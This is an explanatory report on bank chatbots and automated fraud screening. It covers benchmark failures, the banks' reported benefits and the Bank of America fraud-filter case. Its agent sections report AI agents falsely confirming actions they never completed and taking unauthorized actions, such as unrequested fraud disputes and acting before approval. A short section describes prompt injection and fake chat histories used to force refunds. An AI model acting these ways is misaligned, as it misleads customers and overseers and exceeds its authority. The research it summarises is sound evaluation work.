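A better model doesn't necessarily recognise intents better. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) describes an LLM that classified "How do I locate my card?" as a report of a lost or stolen card. According to the test data, the customer was waiting for a new card. A simple program that compared the message with earlier ones classified it correctly. Many people would have made the same mistake as the LLM, because the message is ambiguous. In a bank, this mistake could lead an agent to cancel a card that is already in the post, so it is safer to ask the customer what they mean.

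Chatbot agents often make assumptions when they should ask or check. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in τ-Banking, a simulated bank with 698 documents, and linked about 23% of failures to inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. In one task, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents recommended credit cards without checking the other kinds of account.

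The agents also missed documents they needed. With one search method, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the required documents, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off found 28%. Even when the researchers provided exactly the right documents, the best model passed only 39.7% of the tasks. Putting all 698 documents in the prompt lowered the best score to about 12%. Better search would help, but the agents also misapplied rules they had been given.

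Outdated documents cause a different problem. If a bank raises a fee and leaves the old article online, the search may return both versions, and the LLM can't tell which is current unless the documents are clearly dated. AI agents can create such conflicts too. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents on the work of commercial-bank employees. One agent correctly reported a fee waiver of $138.40 but left servicing instructions that allowed a waiver of $250, so anyone who relied on them later would have waived too much.

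### Invented fees and misapplied rules

An LLM produces likely text, so it may state a typical fee instead of the bank's actual fee. If the chatbot has no document that gives the bank's charge for a foreign transaction, the LLM may still write "3%", because many banks charge about that much. The customer has little reason to doubt such a precise figure.

Banks can check each reply before they send it. NatWest's filters identified invented content with more than 95% accuracy, though on a prepared set of good and bad replies. The τ-Banking results are also fairly encouraging. Two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent invents information missing from the documents, and the models seem to have passed both nearly every time. But two tasks are too few to estimate how often agents would invent information for real customers.

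An agent can also find the correct fee and charge it wrongly. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to credit a business for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, agents deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, and in 23 of those attempts the customer ended up $344.20 short. All four models tested made this mistake.

Sometimes a chatbot follows a genuine rule that applies to someone else. Bank rules vary with the account, the type of card and the customer's history. In one τ-Banking task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require cancelling it. An agent that found only the general advice on lost cards would freeze it, and the customer would have no reason to object.

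Rules can also interact. Another customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the simulated bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

### Actions that did not happen, or should not have

When a bot replies "I've filed your dispute", the customer usually stops following up, so a false confirmation can be worse than an error message. In *Bank-World*, one agent told a business customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when the agent had only asked another team to release it. Across the four models, 10 of 32 attempts at this task failed the check on how the agent reported the truck's status.

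Even when the agent decided correctly, it often left the work unfinished. Rupawalla found that the agent made the right main decision in 574 attempts at single-request tasks but didn't complete the required actions in 173 of them (30%). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes. A bank therefore can't rely on a polite closing message or the absence of errors to show that a task is complete. It can have software check that a dispute exists before the bot confirms it.

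*AgentChangeBench* (2025) gives an example of better reporting. A customer asks the agent to unlock a card and dispute an unauthorised charge of $149.99. The agent unlocks the card but fails to file the dispute, so it reports the error and offers to transfer the customer to a person. A careful employee might also have asked why the customer wanted to unlock a card after an unauthorised charge.

Agents also take unauthorized actions. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the τ-Banking test, describes models that correctly ordered a replacement card but then filed a fraud dispute nobody had requested. In nine *Bank-World* tasks that required approval, agents carried out the action in 255 attempts. In 41 of those attempts, the action didn't match the approval, and in 31 of the 41, the agent acted before anyone had approved anything. One of the four models, Grok 4.7, made no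 such mistakes.

### Manipulated instructions

An LLM receives the bank's instructions and the customer's message as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes a message that the model may treat as an instruction, such as an order to ignore the refund rules. An attacker can also paste in a fake chat history in which the bot has already agreed to a refund.

NatWest's testers tried fake histories, computer code and messages in other languages, and the bank then tightened its filters. According to Atreya and colleagues, the filters on incoming messages detected prompt injections and hate speech with more than 98% accuracy. That may be good enough for a bot that only routes customers to a team, but it is less reassuring for one that can move money, because an attacker may be able to keep trying until a message gets through.

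Customers can also fool a chatbot with an ordinary lie. In one τ-Banking task, the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, although the system shows that the customer's dispute is still under review. Many agents paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attributed about 4% of failures to trusting the customer too readily. A bank can prevent this particular error by designing the refund tool to block payment until the dispute's status is "approved".

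### When the bot hands over to a person

A chatbot may escalate a conversation when the customer asks for a person, the classifier is unsure of the customer's intent, a tool fails, or the conversation contains signs that the customer is vulnerable. NatWest uses a separate LLM to detect such situations and direct the customer to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. The LLM's precision and recall were both above 90%.

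At that level, a bank would still miss some people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 chats should go to a person. With 90% recall, the bot fails to hand over 50 of those customers, and with 90% precision, it also hands over 50 customers who didn't need it. The NatWest test used prepared trigger phrases, so real customers may be harder to detect. For example, someone in serious trouble may write calmly.

Stronger models seem to handle escalation better. Sierra reports that as customers became more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for the right handover procedure, while weaker models continued with their original plan. A bank that doesn't want to rely on the model to escalate can keep a "talk to a person" button on the screen throughout the chat.

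A bank's targets can discourage the transfer of customers to human employees. Many contact centres track the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching one. A contact counts as contained whether the bot solved the problem or the customer gave up.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bot, and the bank then hides the button for reaching a person until the bot has failed three times:

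| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Customer reaches a person | 300 | 200 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

The bot has solved no more problems, and twice as many customers have given up, yet a manager with a containment target would appear to have succeeded. The bank could detect the failure by counting customers who return with the same problem, or by contacting a sample of those who left without reaching a person.

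In 2023, the CFPB similarly argued that large savings could lead firms to push customers towards chatbots even if the service got worse, especially where customers can't choose their provider, as with mortgage servicers. It also suggested that some firms might deliberately withhold access to staff, because an automated system may be less likely to waive a fee.

### The 2023 study and the "doom loop"

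For its June 2023 study, the CFPB reviewed the market and found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots. It also drew on press releases, academic papers, surveys and complaints from the public. The complaints it quotes date from 2020 to early 2023, and some concern debt collection or credit reports rather than banking.

One customer had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". Another person wanted to contest a debt but had no account, and the chat kept asking them to log in. The study calls such cases "doom loops", in which the bot can't handle the problem, so it repeats itself and offers no way to reach a person.

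In another complaint, a chat agent told a customer that a dispute would be opened and a provisional credit paid within 48 hours. A week later, there was no dispute. A second agent confirmed this and promised to open one, but it still hadn't appeared after another 48 hours. The agents may have been employees following a script, and the CFPB criticised rigid scripts as well as chatbots.

A bot may also fail to recognise when a customer invokes a legal right, according to the study. In the United States, a customer's report of a wrong or unauthorised electronic transfer is a notice of error, which the bank must investigate. If a customer writes "money has gone from my account and it wasn't me", but the bot starts a dispute only when a message contains the word "dispute", the bank may never begin the required investigation.

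Complaints show how chatbots fail, but not how often, since satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. The CFPB cited a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed help from a person after the chatbot failed them. That survey covered chatbots in general, so it doesn't give a failure rate for bank chatbots.

### What has changed since 2023

LLMs don't need the customer to use an exact phrase, so they should be much better at recognising a dispute. Yu and colleagues tested seven models on 20 banking tasks, several of them about disputed transfers. The models reached the right result in 132 of 140 runs (94.3%), but only eight runs (5.7%) also followed every required step.

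In one of these tasks, a cash machine gives a customer $60 but takes $100 from the account. The simulated bank requires customers to confirm a spoken report in writing, so under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, it must tell the customer about this requirement and where to send the letter. If an agent files the dispute without telling the customer this, the record looks perfect, but the customer may never send the letter.

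Some of the required steps were the researchers' own controls, so the 5.7% doesn't show how often the models broke the law. An LLM judged many of the runs. In a check of 120 runs across all the industries tested, an expert agreed with 95% of the LLM's decisions to fail a run, so overly strict judging doesn't explain the low score. The seven models were not the newest, and newer ones may do better.

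Having software submit the dispute instead of the model didn't solve this problem. One model passed 18.3% of all tasks when it submitted cases itself and 20.8% when software submitted the confirmed draft, with both versions scored on the same requirements. The difference was not statistically significant. Submitting only a confirmed draft can stop an agent from filing the wrong amount, but it doesn't make the agent give a required notice.

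In 2025, the CFPB's new leadership halted much of the agency's work and withdrew 67 guidance documents. The chatbot study was never binding, according to a note in it. The duty to investigate errors comes from Regulation E.

### How well agents do in tests

Many tests of customer-service agents follow τ-bench, which researchers at Sierra introduced in 2024. An LLM plays the customer, and the agent receives tools and a company policy. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the correct state. The researchers repeat each task several times and report how often the agent succeeds on one try and the share of tasks on which it succeeds every time.

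Good agents now do well on the older versions of τ-bench, which cover airlines, shops and telecoms. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 90% of τ²-bench tasks on average, and 82% of them in all three runs. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

τ-Banking is much harder. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33. When it came out in March 2026, the best agent passed 25.5% on one try, and no agent passed more than 13.4% on all four. GPT-5.5 later raised those figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score on one try has therefore doubled within the year.

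In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with a broader one that covers finance, sales, support and other business work. The firm keeps the new test's tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed 41.6% of the 657 workflows without breaking a rule.

*Bank-World* tested more recent models than those in the published τ-Banking results. Its 50 tasks are ones that bank employees do, rather than customers, and each model tried each task eight times. Half the tasks are single requests. In the other half, a simulated manager supplies information and changes the instructions along the way. Li and colleagues' test, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in five kinds of business. Its digital-bank tasks involve IT support for staff, so its results are better evidence about consistency than about banking.

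| Test | Model | Passed on one try | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 tries) |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 tries) |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| *Bank-World*, single request | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% (8 tries) |
| *Bank-World*, with a manager | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% (8 tries) |

These scores don't mean that a bank's chatbot fails half its customers. Test designers choose difficult tasks, while many real customers only want to know their balance. The tests also compare models with each other rather than with bank employees, who skip steps too. But real customers can be vaguer and angrier than simulated ones. The models that graded the attempts in *Bank-World* were also among those tested, which weakens its results, although two graders agreed on about 98% of passes and failures.

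Long tasks are difficult partly because small error rates compound. Suppose an agent has to identify the customer, find the payment, freeze the card, file the dispute and give the required notice, and gets each step right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). At a bank with 10,000 such cases a month, about 1,400 would include at least one mistake. The chance of getting every step right falls to 74% over ten steps and 37% over 33.

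Errors tend to cluster in the same difficult cases. Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half of the Thinkingbox tasks 20 times in a row. It would almost never have done so if it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, so it must be dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

A bank can use a model that reliably passes some tasks and fails others if it knows which tasks are which. Of the 25 *Bank-World* tasks with a manager, GPT-6.1 Sol passed five every time and failed eleven every time. Grok 4.7 passed 22 at least once but none every time. Their average scores were fairly close, at 42.5% and 36.5%, but a bank could consider automating the five tasks Sol always passed, while Grok had no such tasks.

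Eight passes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a bank would need to see about 300 passes in a row.

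## What benefits have banks reported, and how well are they measured?

Automated systems let banks answer customers at any hour and check millions of payments within seconds, which they could not do with staff alone. Banks and card networks also say these systems solve customers' problems, save money and prevent fraud. Those claims are harder to judge, because nearly all come from the companies' own records and few include the figures needed to check them.

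### Counting interactions

Bank of America (2026) reports that its customers have had 3.8 billion interactions with its chatbot, Erica, since 2018, based on figures updated in October. The bank now counts nearly 200 million interactions a quarter, from more than 24 million customers.

That is heavy use, but an interaction can be very brief. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) announced the three-billionth interaction and said customers had spent 18.7 million hours with Erica, an average of about 22 seconds per interaction. The bank also counted 1.7 billion "proactive" messages, such as a notice about where a balance is heading, but did not say whether the 3 billion included them. If they were included, the bank started more than half of the interactions itself.

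Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) uses "interactions" even more loosely. Its total of 30 billion combines logins and alerts, and only 16.6 billion were logins.

Usage figures also don't show whether customers were satisfied or had to keep repeating the same question. EMARKETER's *Bank of America’s digital prowess keeps growing* reports that 20.6 million customers used Erica nearly 700 million times in 2025, or about 34 times each on average. The figure is mildly encouraging, since few people would use a tool that often if it never helped them.

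### Three definitions of success

Banks report very different success rates, at least partly because they count different things. DBS (2026), a Singapore bank and the largest in South-East Asia, says its retail chatbot, digibot, resolved nine in ten queries in the first half of 2026 without a follow-up call. NatWest Group (2026) says its chatbot, Cora, handled 7.1 million conversations over the same six months and completed 3.8 million of them "entirely digitally".

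| Chatbot | Reported success | What the bank counts |
|---|---|---|
| Erica | Over 98% | Users who find the information they need |
| digibot | 90% | Queries resolved without a follow-up call |
| Cora | 54% | Conversations completed entirely digitally |

A single chatbot could achieve all three scores. Suppose 400 customers have 1,000 conversations with it. An employee joins 460 of the conversations by live chat, and the other 54% involve only the chatbot. Customers ring the bank after 100 of the 1,000 conversations, so 90% need no follow-up call. Of the 400 customers, 392 find what they want at least once, which is 98% of users. The banks don't explain their methods well enough to rule this out. Bank of America doesn't say how it arrived at 98%, and DBS doesn't say how long it waits for a follow-up call before it counts a query as resolved.

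None of these measures shows that the chatbot solved the customer's problem. One NatWest customer complained in July 2024 that 45 minutes with Cora had resolved nothing, according to *DRN-5596137*, a case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Cora's score is in effect a containment rate, so it can include customers who give up. DBS's measure is somewhat better because it is based on what customers do next, but it too would miss anyone who gave up or went to a branch.

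During 2025, NatWest extended generative AI from four to 21 of Cora's "journeys", or types of request. In these journeys, the share of queries resolved without an employee was about 20 percentage points higher than in equivalent journeys without generative AI, according to NatWest Group's *Sustainability review*. The bank doesn't say whether it assigned customers at random, so some of the gap may come from easier questions in the journeys with generative AI.

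The improvement across all of Cora's conversations looks much smaller. The share that needed no employee was 50% in 2025 and about 54% in the first half of 2026. NatWest Group's *Innovation and digitalisation* gives the 2025 figure for retail customers only, but the 2026 figure may include other customers, so the comparison is rough.

### Chatbots for business customers

DBS publishes figures on the use of Joy, its chatbot for companies, and on the change in work for staff, which banks report less often. In the first half of 2026, Joy's active users in Singapore rose by 61% and its chats by 22%, while calls and emails to customer service fell by 7%. DBS doesn't give the underlying numbers or say which earlier period it used for comparison.

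Suppose companies previously started 100,000 chats and made 100,000 calls. They would now start 22,000 more chats and make 7,000 fewer calls, so about 15,000 of the extra chats would not have replaced a call. Some of those customers may have tried the chatbot and then called anyway. Others may have asked something they would never have called about, such as whether a payment to a supplier had gone through. Answering those questions helps the customer but doesn't save the bank any work.

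Bank of America's Erica handles more than 40% of client interactions in CashPro Chat, a similar service for businesses. The bank doesn't say how many of those clients got what they needed.

### Satisfaction and complaints

DBS (2025) reported that satisfaction with Joy rose by more than 23% during trials that began in February 2025. Satisfaction rose by 17% in the first half of 2026. The bank did not publish the scores or the number of customers who gave them. IBM, which supplies technology for Cora, quotes a NatWest director who claims "up to 150% improvement in satisfaction" on some questions. That could mean a rise from 20% of customers satisfied to 50%, or from 40% to 100%.

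Independent evidence on Cora is mixed and not very representative. Cora averages 4.59 out of 5 from 6,057 reviews on a consumer site, according to Smart Money People's *NatWest Group* (2026). About 84% of reviewers gave it five stars and 5% gave it one, including a customer who described going round in a loop and then waiting three hours for a person. People choose whether to write a review, so these ratings may not reflect the views of all customers.

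NatWest's reportable complaints rose from 239,000 in 2024 to 255,000 in 2025. The bank attributes this partly to customers it took over from Sainsbury's Bank, and partly to greater awareness and more fraud. Without a separate count of complaints about Cora, the total can't be used to test the claims made for the chatbot.

### Waiting times and savings

A chatbot should shorten queues if it takes simple questions away from staff, but none of the three banks reports an average waiting time alongside these figures. DBS mentioned "shorter wait times" for Joy but didn't say how long they were. NatWest says Cora lets it give faster service to customers who need a person, but it doesn't say how much faster.

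NatWest Group (2026) reports that AI saved more than 70,000 hours in retail banking in 2025 by summarising calls and simplifying replies to complaints. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is the work of about 41 full-time employees. NatWest says that around 9,000 customer support staff benefited from AI summaries. If those staff saved all the hours, each saved about eight hours in the year. The bank doesn't explain how it measured the hours or what staff did with the time.

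NatWest also says that AI "contributed to" £100 million of extra capacity for investment, along with a simpler organisation and a move to cloud computing. It doesn't say how much of the sum came from AI.

According to The Business Times' *DBS says AI push is paying off* (2026), DBS puts the economic value of its AI at S$1 billion in 2025, up from S$750 million in 2024. The bank got the 2025 figure by comparing customers who were offered AI-driven services with a control group. This method is stronger because the control group gives an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, which most of the other claims lack.

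However, the total covers far more than chatbots and fraud detection. DBS has more than 2,000 models in over 430 uses, and its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, says automated "nudges" to customers have helped bring in new business. A nudge that persuades someone to buy an investment makes money for the bank whether or not the customer gains from it. Tan also expects the value of AI to become harder to isolate as employees use it throughout their work.

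### What "fraud prevented" assumes

UK Finance reports that British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. It estimates that banks prevented 70p of every £1 attempted, based on dividing the £1.68 billion by £2.38 billion, the total that banks blocked or criminals stole.

The calculation assumes that criminals would have got all the money that banks blocked. Some attempts would have failed anyway, because the shop would have refused the order or the account was nearly empty. Repeated attempts can also inflate the total. The fraudster at Ant International got through on the third try, so a bank that counted every blocked attempt would have recorded two prevented frauds.

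A total of blocked payments may also include payments by honest customers. Visa (2025) reported that it had blocked 144% more "suspected" fraud over the Black Friday weekend of 2025 than a year earlier, but didn't give the earlier figure or say how much of the suspected fraud proved to be real. In the earlier example of a million payments, the system flagged 5,398, of which 400 were fraudulent. If each flagged payment was for £400 and the bank blocked them all, it could claim to have stopped £2.2 million of suspected fraud, although only £160,000 of that was fraud.

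Visa adds that criminals were more active in 2025, so even an unchanged system would probably have blocked more. UK Finance treats the 11% rise in prevented fraud as a further sign that attacks increased.

The amount of fraud prevented can fall even when protection improves. In British online, telephone and mobile banking, it fell by 10% in 2025, to £240.2 million, but losses fell by 27%, to £104.4 million. The share of attempted fraud that banks stopped, by value, therefore rose from 65% to 70%.

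Sometimes what would have happened without intervention is fairly clear. In April 2025, an employee at a British bank branch called the police about two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back for another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in their van. The call was part of a scheme that trains branch staff to recognise likely victims. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, or about £4,900 for each emergency call.

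When nobody can observe what would have happened without a system, losses are a better guide to its benefit than blocked payments. Visa has published both for enumeration attacks, in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations. Visa's network blocked 13% more of these attacks over six months, according to the company's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026) reports that losses from them were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The two figures together are more convincing than either alone, but losses may have fallen because criminals switched to something else. Ant International's randomised comparison of its models is much better evidence that a model itself reduced fraud.

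### Percentage cuts in false positives

In February 2024, Mastercard (2024) announced a new version of the system that helps banks score card payments. It said its own analysis, done before the launch, had shown a fall of more than 85% in false positives. Mastercard didn't publish the number of false positives before or after that fall.

The same percentage can describe a large or a tiny improvement. The bank in the earlier example wrongly flags 4,998 honest payments in a million. An 85% cut would reduce that to about 750, sparing more than 4,200 customers. The same cut at a bank that began with 100 wrongly flagged payments would spare 85.

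A bank can also cut false positives without improving its model, by raising the threshold for flagging a transaction and missing more fraud. Mastercard reported that detection improved too, by 20% on average. That would rule out this explanation if both results came from the same test at the same threshold, but Mastercard didn't say whether they did.

In some instances, Mastercard's "initial modelling" showed a 300% increase in detection, meaning the new system caught four times as much fraud as the old one. The gain is that large partly because the old system did poorly in those instances, catching at most a quarter of the fraud.

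More recently, Mastercard (2026) reported that 83% of industry leaders say AI has reduced false positives and the loss of customers. They may well be right, but a survey of opinions can't measure how many legitimate payments banks stopped blocking.

### What happened to losses

National statistics avoid some of these problems because they count money criminals actually took. But they reflect the combined effect of all defences, so they can't show how much of a change came from AI.

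Losses to British card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, according to UK Finance. But the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, as criminals took smaller sums from more cards. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and stronger customer checks with reducing the loss per case, so not all of the improvement is due to fraud models. Banks refund nearly all these losses, but customers still have to cancel their cards and report the fraud.

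The improvement hasn't extended to authorised-payment scams. Between 2024 and 2025, annual British losses from unauthorised fraud fell by £41 million, while losses from authorised scams rose by £92 million. Visa (2026) describes criminals moving from technical attacks to manipulating people as payment security improves. If that is right, some of the losses that card networks prevent are replaced by losses from bank transfers. These figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since many of the scams recorded in 2025 began well before then.

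Businesses lost less in 2025 to the scams that most concern them. Their losses from invoice scams fell by 13%, to £28.0 million. Losses from CEO fraud, in which a criminal impersonates a company's boss, fell by 56%, to £4.8 million, but there were only 171 cases, so a few large ones could account for much of the fall. Businesses still lost £75.6 million to authorised scams of all kinds, according to UK Finance (2026). Fraudulent payments are harder to detect in business accounts because large payments are normal there.

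For individual banks, the best figures come from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, which published the value of authorised scams per £1 million sent. NatWest's rate fell 31%, from £134 in 2022 to £92 in 2023. Total British losses from these scams fell by only 5% over the same period, so NatWest seems to have improved faster than the industry. These figures are better evidence than the bank's more recent statement that AI is "already keeping more customers safe", which it gave without a number. But they don't show whether NatWest's models, warnings or staff caused the drop, and they predate most of the bank's generative AI.

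### Speed and availability

Whatever the true values of these disputed percentages, a bank can't offer instant payments on a large scale unless software makes the first decision on nearly every payment. In the third quarter of 2026, Bank of America's customers sent and received 500 million payments through Zelle, an American service for near-instant transfers. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken 83 million hours, or about 170,000 people working full time for the whole quarter. The bank has about 210,000 employees in total. Even if it could hire the reviewers, the payments would no longer be instant. Mastercard's system, by comparison, produces its score in under 50 milliseconds. A bank using such software still has to decide which few payments to slow down.

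Automation can also shorten checks that used to take days. NatWest introduced AI-based identity checks for about a million commercial customers in 2025. The customer sends documents digitally, and software looks for signs of tampering and compares the customer's face with the photograph. According to the bank, this takes minutes instead of days and removes the need to pay someone to certify the documents. NatWest gives no average times, but a change from days to minutes is too large to be measurement error. The bank also doesn't report how many forgeries the checks miss or how many genuine customers they reject, so it is less clear how well they work.

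Another clear benefit is round-the-clock service. A small business can ask Joy about a missing payment at midnight, and a customer who notices a theft at 3am shouldn't have to wait until morning to block a card. But most NatWest customers still preferred to report suspected fraud by phone when the bank announced its agreement with OpenAI in March 2025, according to RTÉ.

Customers also need the answers they get at midnight to be correct. At DBS, experienced customer-service employees assess the chatbot Joy's answers after chats end and call customers back to correct any inaccuracies.

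## What happened when banks let automated screening decide alone?

When banks let simple software decide who was committing fraud, they cut off many honest customers, some for months. Other banks relied for years on screening that left out most of what it should have covered. The software was often crude, but managers decided how much power to give it and whether anyone would check the results.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

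In 2020, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states onto prepaid debit cards. The pandemic had put millions of people out of work, and criminals were claiming benefits in other people's names and stealing from the cards of genuine claimants. Reports of unauthorised transactions, which banks are legally required to investigate, rose sharply that summer.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Bank of America gives the fullest public account of what the bank did next. The order is a settlement that the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

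Until late September 2020, the bank's staff could check a customer's claim by comparing the place of the transaction with the customer's home and usual habits, or by calling the customer. If the money had come from one of the bank's own cash machines, they could also look at the camera footage.

On 28 September, the bank replaced these checks with an automated "fraud filter" with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, denied the claim and generally froze the customer's account. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes the filter as "a simple set of flags", meaning fixed rules rather than a trained classifier.

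Californian cardholders later sued the bank. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) explains that the first indicator applied to transactions made with a PIN. Every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal met this indicator, so the bank denied them all.

Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe and record the PIN as the customer types it, so these claims can be true, although the need for a PIN gives some reason for suspicion. The Californian benefit cards had only a magnetic stripe until July 2021, although the bank had been putting chips, which are harder to copy, in its ordinary debit cards since 2014. The bank says its contract with the state didn't provide for chips.

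This indicator flagged every cash-machine claim, false or honest, so the bank could have got the same result without software by refusing to pay any of them. Its recall for these claims was 100%, but its precision was only the share of them that were false to begin with. If 60% were false, then 40% of the people rejected had really been robbed.

### Who lost money

The bank relied on the filter alone for more than eight months and used it to deny claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB counts about 188,000 denied claims from "Affected Consumers", whom it defines as people the bank wrongly turned down. Some of them may still have been criminals, because the order separately excludes from compensation anyone the state found ineligible for benefits. The CFPB doesn't give the share of flagged claims that were false, so outsiders can't calculate the filter's precision.

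The court's order describes several customers' experiences, based on their own statements. One woman's card failed at a supermarket checkout on 30 December 2020. Her account had held more than $9,000 a week earlier but now held $8.37. Someone had withdrawn $1,000 a day for eight days and then another $760. She reported the theft the same day, and the bank's letter closing her claim was dated the next day. The bank froze her account for 77 days. It repaid the money in April, 96 days after she reported the theft and five days after lawyers filed the combined lawsuit.

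Another woman was about 127 miles from the cash machine when someone took $1,003 from her account. Comparing locations was one of the checks the bank had dropped. The bank denied her claim one business day after she made it, then notified her of a refund in a letter dated the day after she sued.

The lawyers had reason to choose sympathetic people to represent the rest, so these customers may not be typical. Still, the bank decided to pay their claims when it reviewed them again.

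### Reversing earlier refunds

The bank also applied the filter to claims it had already settled. Between April and late September 2020, it had investigated and paid more than 11,000 claims from Californians that the new filter would have rejected. It then reversed all of these refunds.

One man reported an unauthorised withdrawal of $1,000 in July. In early September, the bank told him that it had finished its investigation and that his refund was permanent. A month later, it took the $1,000 back, which left his account overdrawn. New benefit payments then went towards the overdraft.

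The bank could use these old claims to test the filter, because its investigators had already reached conclusions about them. The filter and the investigators disagreed on more than 11,000 claims. The investigators were probably wrong about some, but the bank could have re-examined a few hundred of the disputed claims to find out whether the filter was right more often than they were. Instead, it assumed that the filter was right every time. According to the CFPB, until at least December 2021 the bank corrected these reversals only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

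### How customers could get their money back

A freeze stopped new benefit payments as well as spending. Some customers missed phone and utility bills or paid late fees. The CFPB also links the freezes to evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions.

When the bank wrote to Californians to deny their claims, it didn't mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020, it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after the freeze began, but some customers never received one. Call-centre agents sometimes told callers, wrongly, that the state had ordered the freeze.

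To unfreeze their accounts, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, which ran the benefits. The bank believed the department was better placed to check identities because it had decided who was eligible. That might have been reasonable in normal times, but in July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August, it was answering and resolving 1% of incoming calls.

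Bank of America met with the department dozens of times that summer, and the CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the department couldn't cope. The bank didn't tell the department about the filter before introducing it.

According to the form letter, customers could appeal a denial by asking the bank to reopen the claim, but they had to get through to someone first. Callers to the claims division waited more than an hour on average between September and December 2020. Californians couldn't file a claim online or at a branch.

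The bank required Californians to go through the state unless a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press brought their hardship to the attention of senior executives. Customers without such help had to keep phoning a department that resolved one call in a hundred.

In March 2021, the bank switched from freezing these accounts to "blocking" them. A block still stopped all transactions, but customers could now prove their identity to the bank itself. The bank kept using the filter until June, when a judge issued an injunction. Orrick's *Bank enjoined from administering prepaid debit cards for EDD benefits* (2021) reports that the injunction barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated Californians' claims.

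### Was individual review "unmanageable"?

Bank of America faced real fraud on a very large scale. The CFPB accepts that many criminals obtained benefits and then made false claims to get more money. According to the bank's explanation, reported by the Californian broadcaster ABC7 News, a "double-dipping" impostor would spend the benefits on the card, tell the bank that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. The bank admitted that it had also denied many legitimate cardholders. It argued that reopening all the cases would hand large sums back to criminals.

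A bank that paid every claim would therefore have lost a lot of money. But the bank also knew that a denied claim wasn't necessarily false. In a September 2020 presentation, its staff noted that identifying fraud would "require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

The published figures allow a rough check of that statement. The bank used the filter for about 36 weeks, so 188,000 claims come to roughly 5,200 a week. The bank would have needed about 130 full-time investigators if each claim took one hour, or about 390 if each took three. It would have needed more in the busiest weeks, as well as time to train new investigators. Review may have been unmanageable with the staff in place that September, but a bank with around 200,000 employees could probably have found or hired enough people in eight months.

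The bank could also have had investigators review 400 randomly chosen denied claims to estimate, within about five percentage points, what share came from honest customers. At three hours per claim, this would have taken 30 people one week. The CFPB describes no sampling of denied claims, but the bank may have done some testing, because the court redacted a passage about what the bank had determined about the filter.

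From early October to early December 2020, a mistake by the bank kept the freezes from taking effect as intended, so flagged customers could keep using their accounts. This gave the bank another chance to learn, because it could have compared how suspected criminals and other customers spent their money during those two months. When it discovered the problem, it froze most of the flagged accounts in mid-December, and people whose cards had been working for weeks lost access just before Christmas.

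### The fines and what followed

In July 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. The OCC (2022) also found weaknesses in the bank's risk management and internal controls. Both agencies ordered the bank to compensate customers, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. Under the CFPB's order, the bank may no longer deny these cardholders' claims or freeze their accounts solely because of an automated filter.

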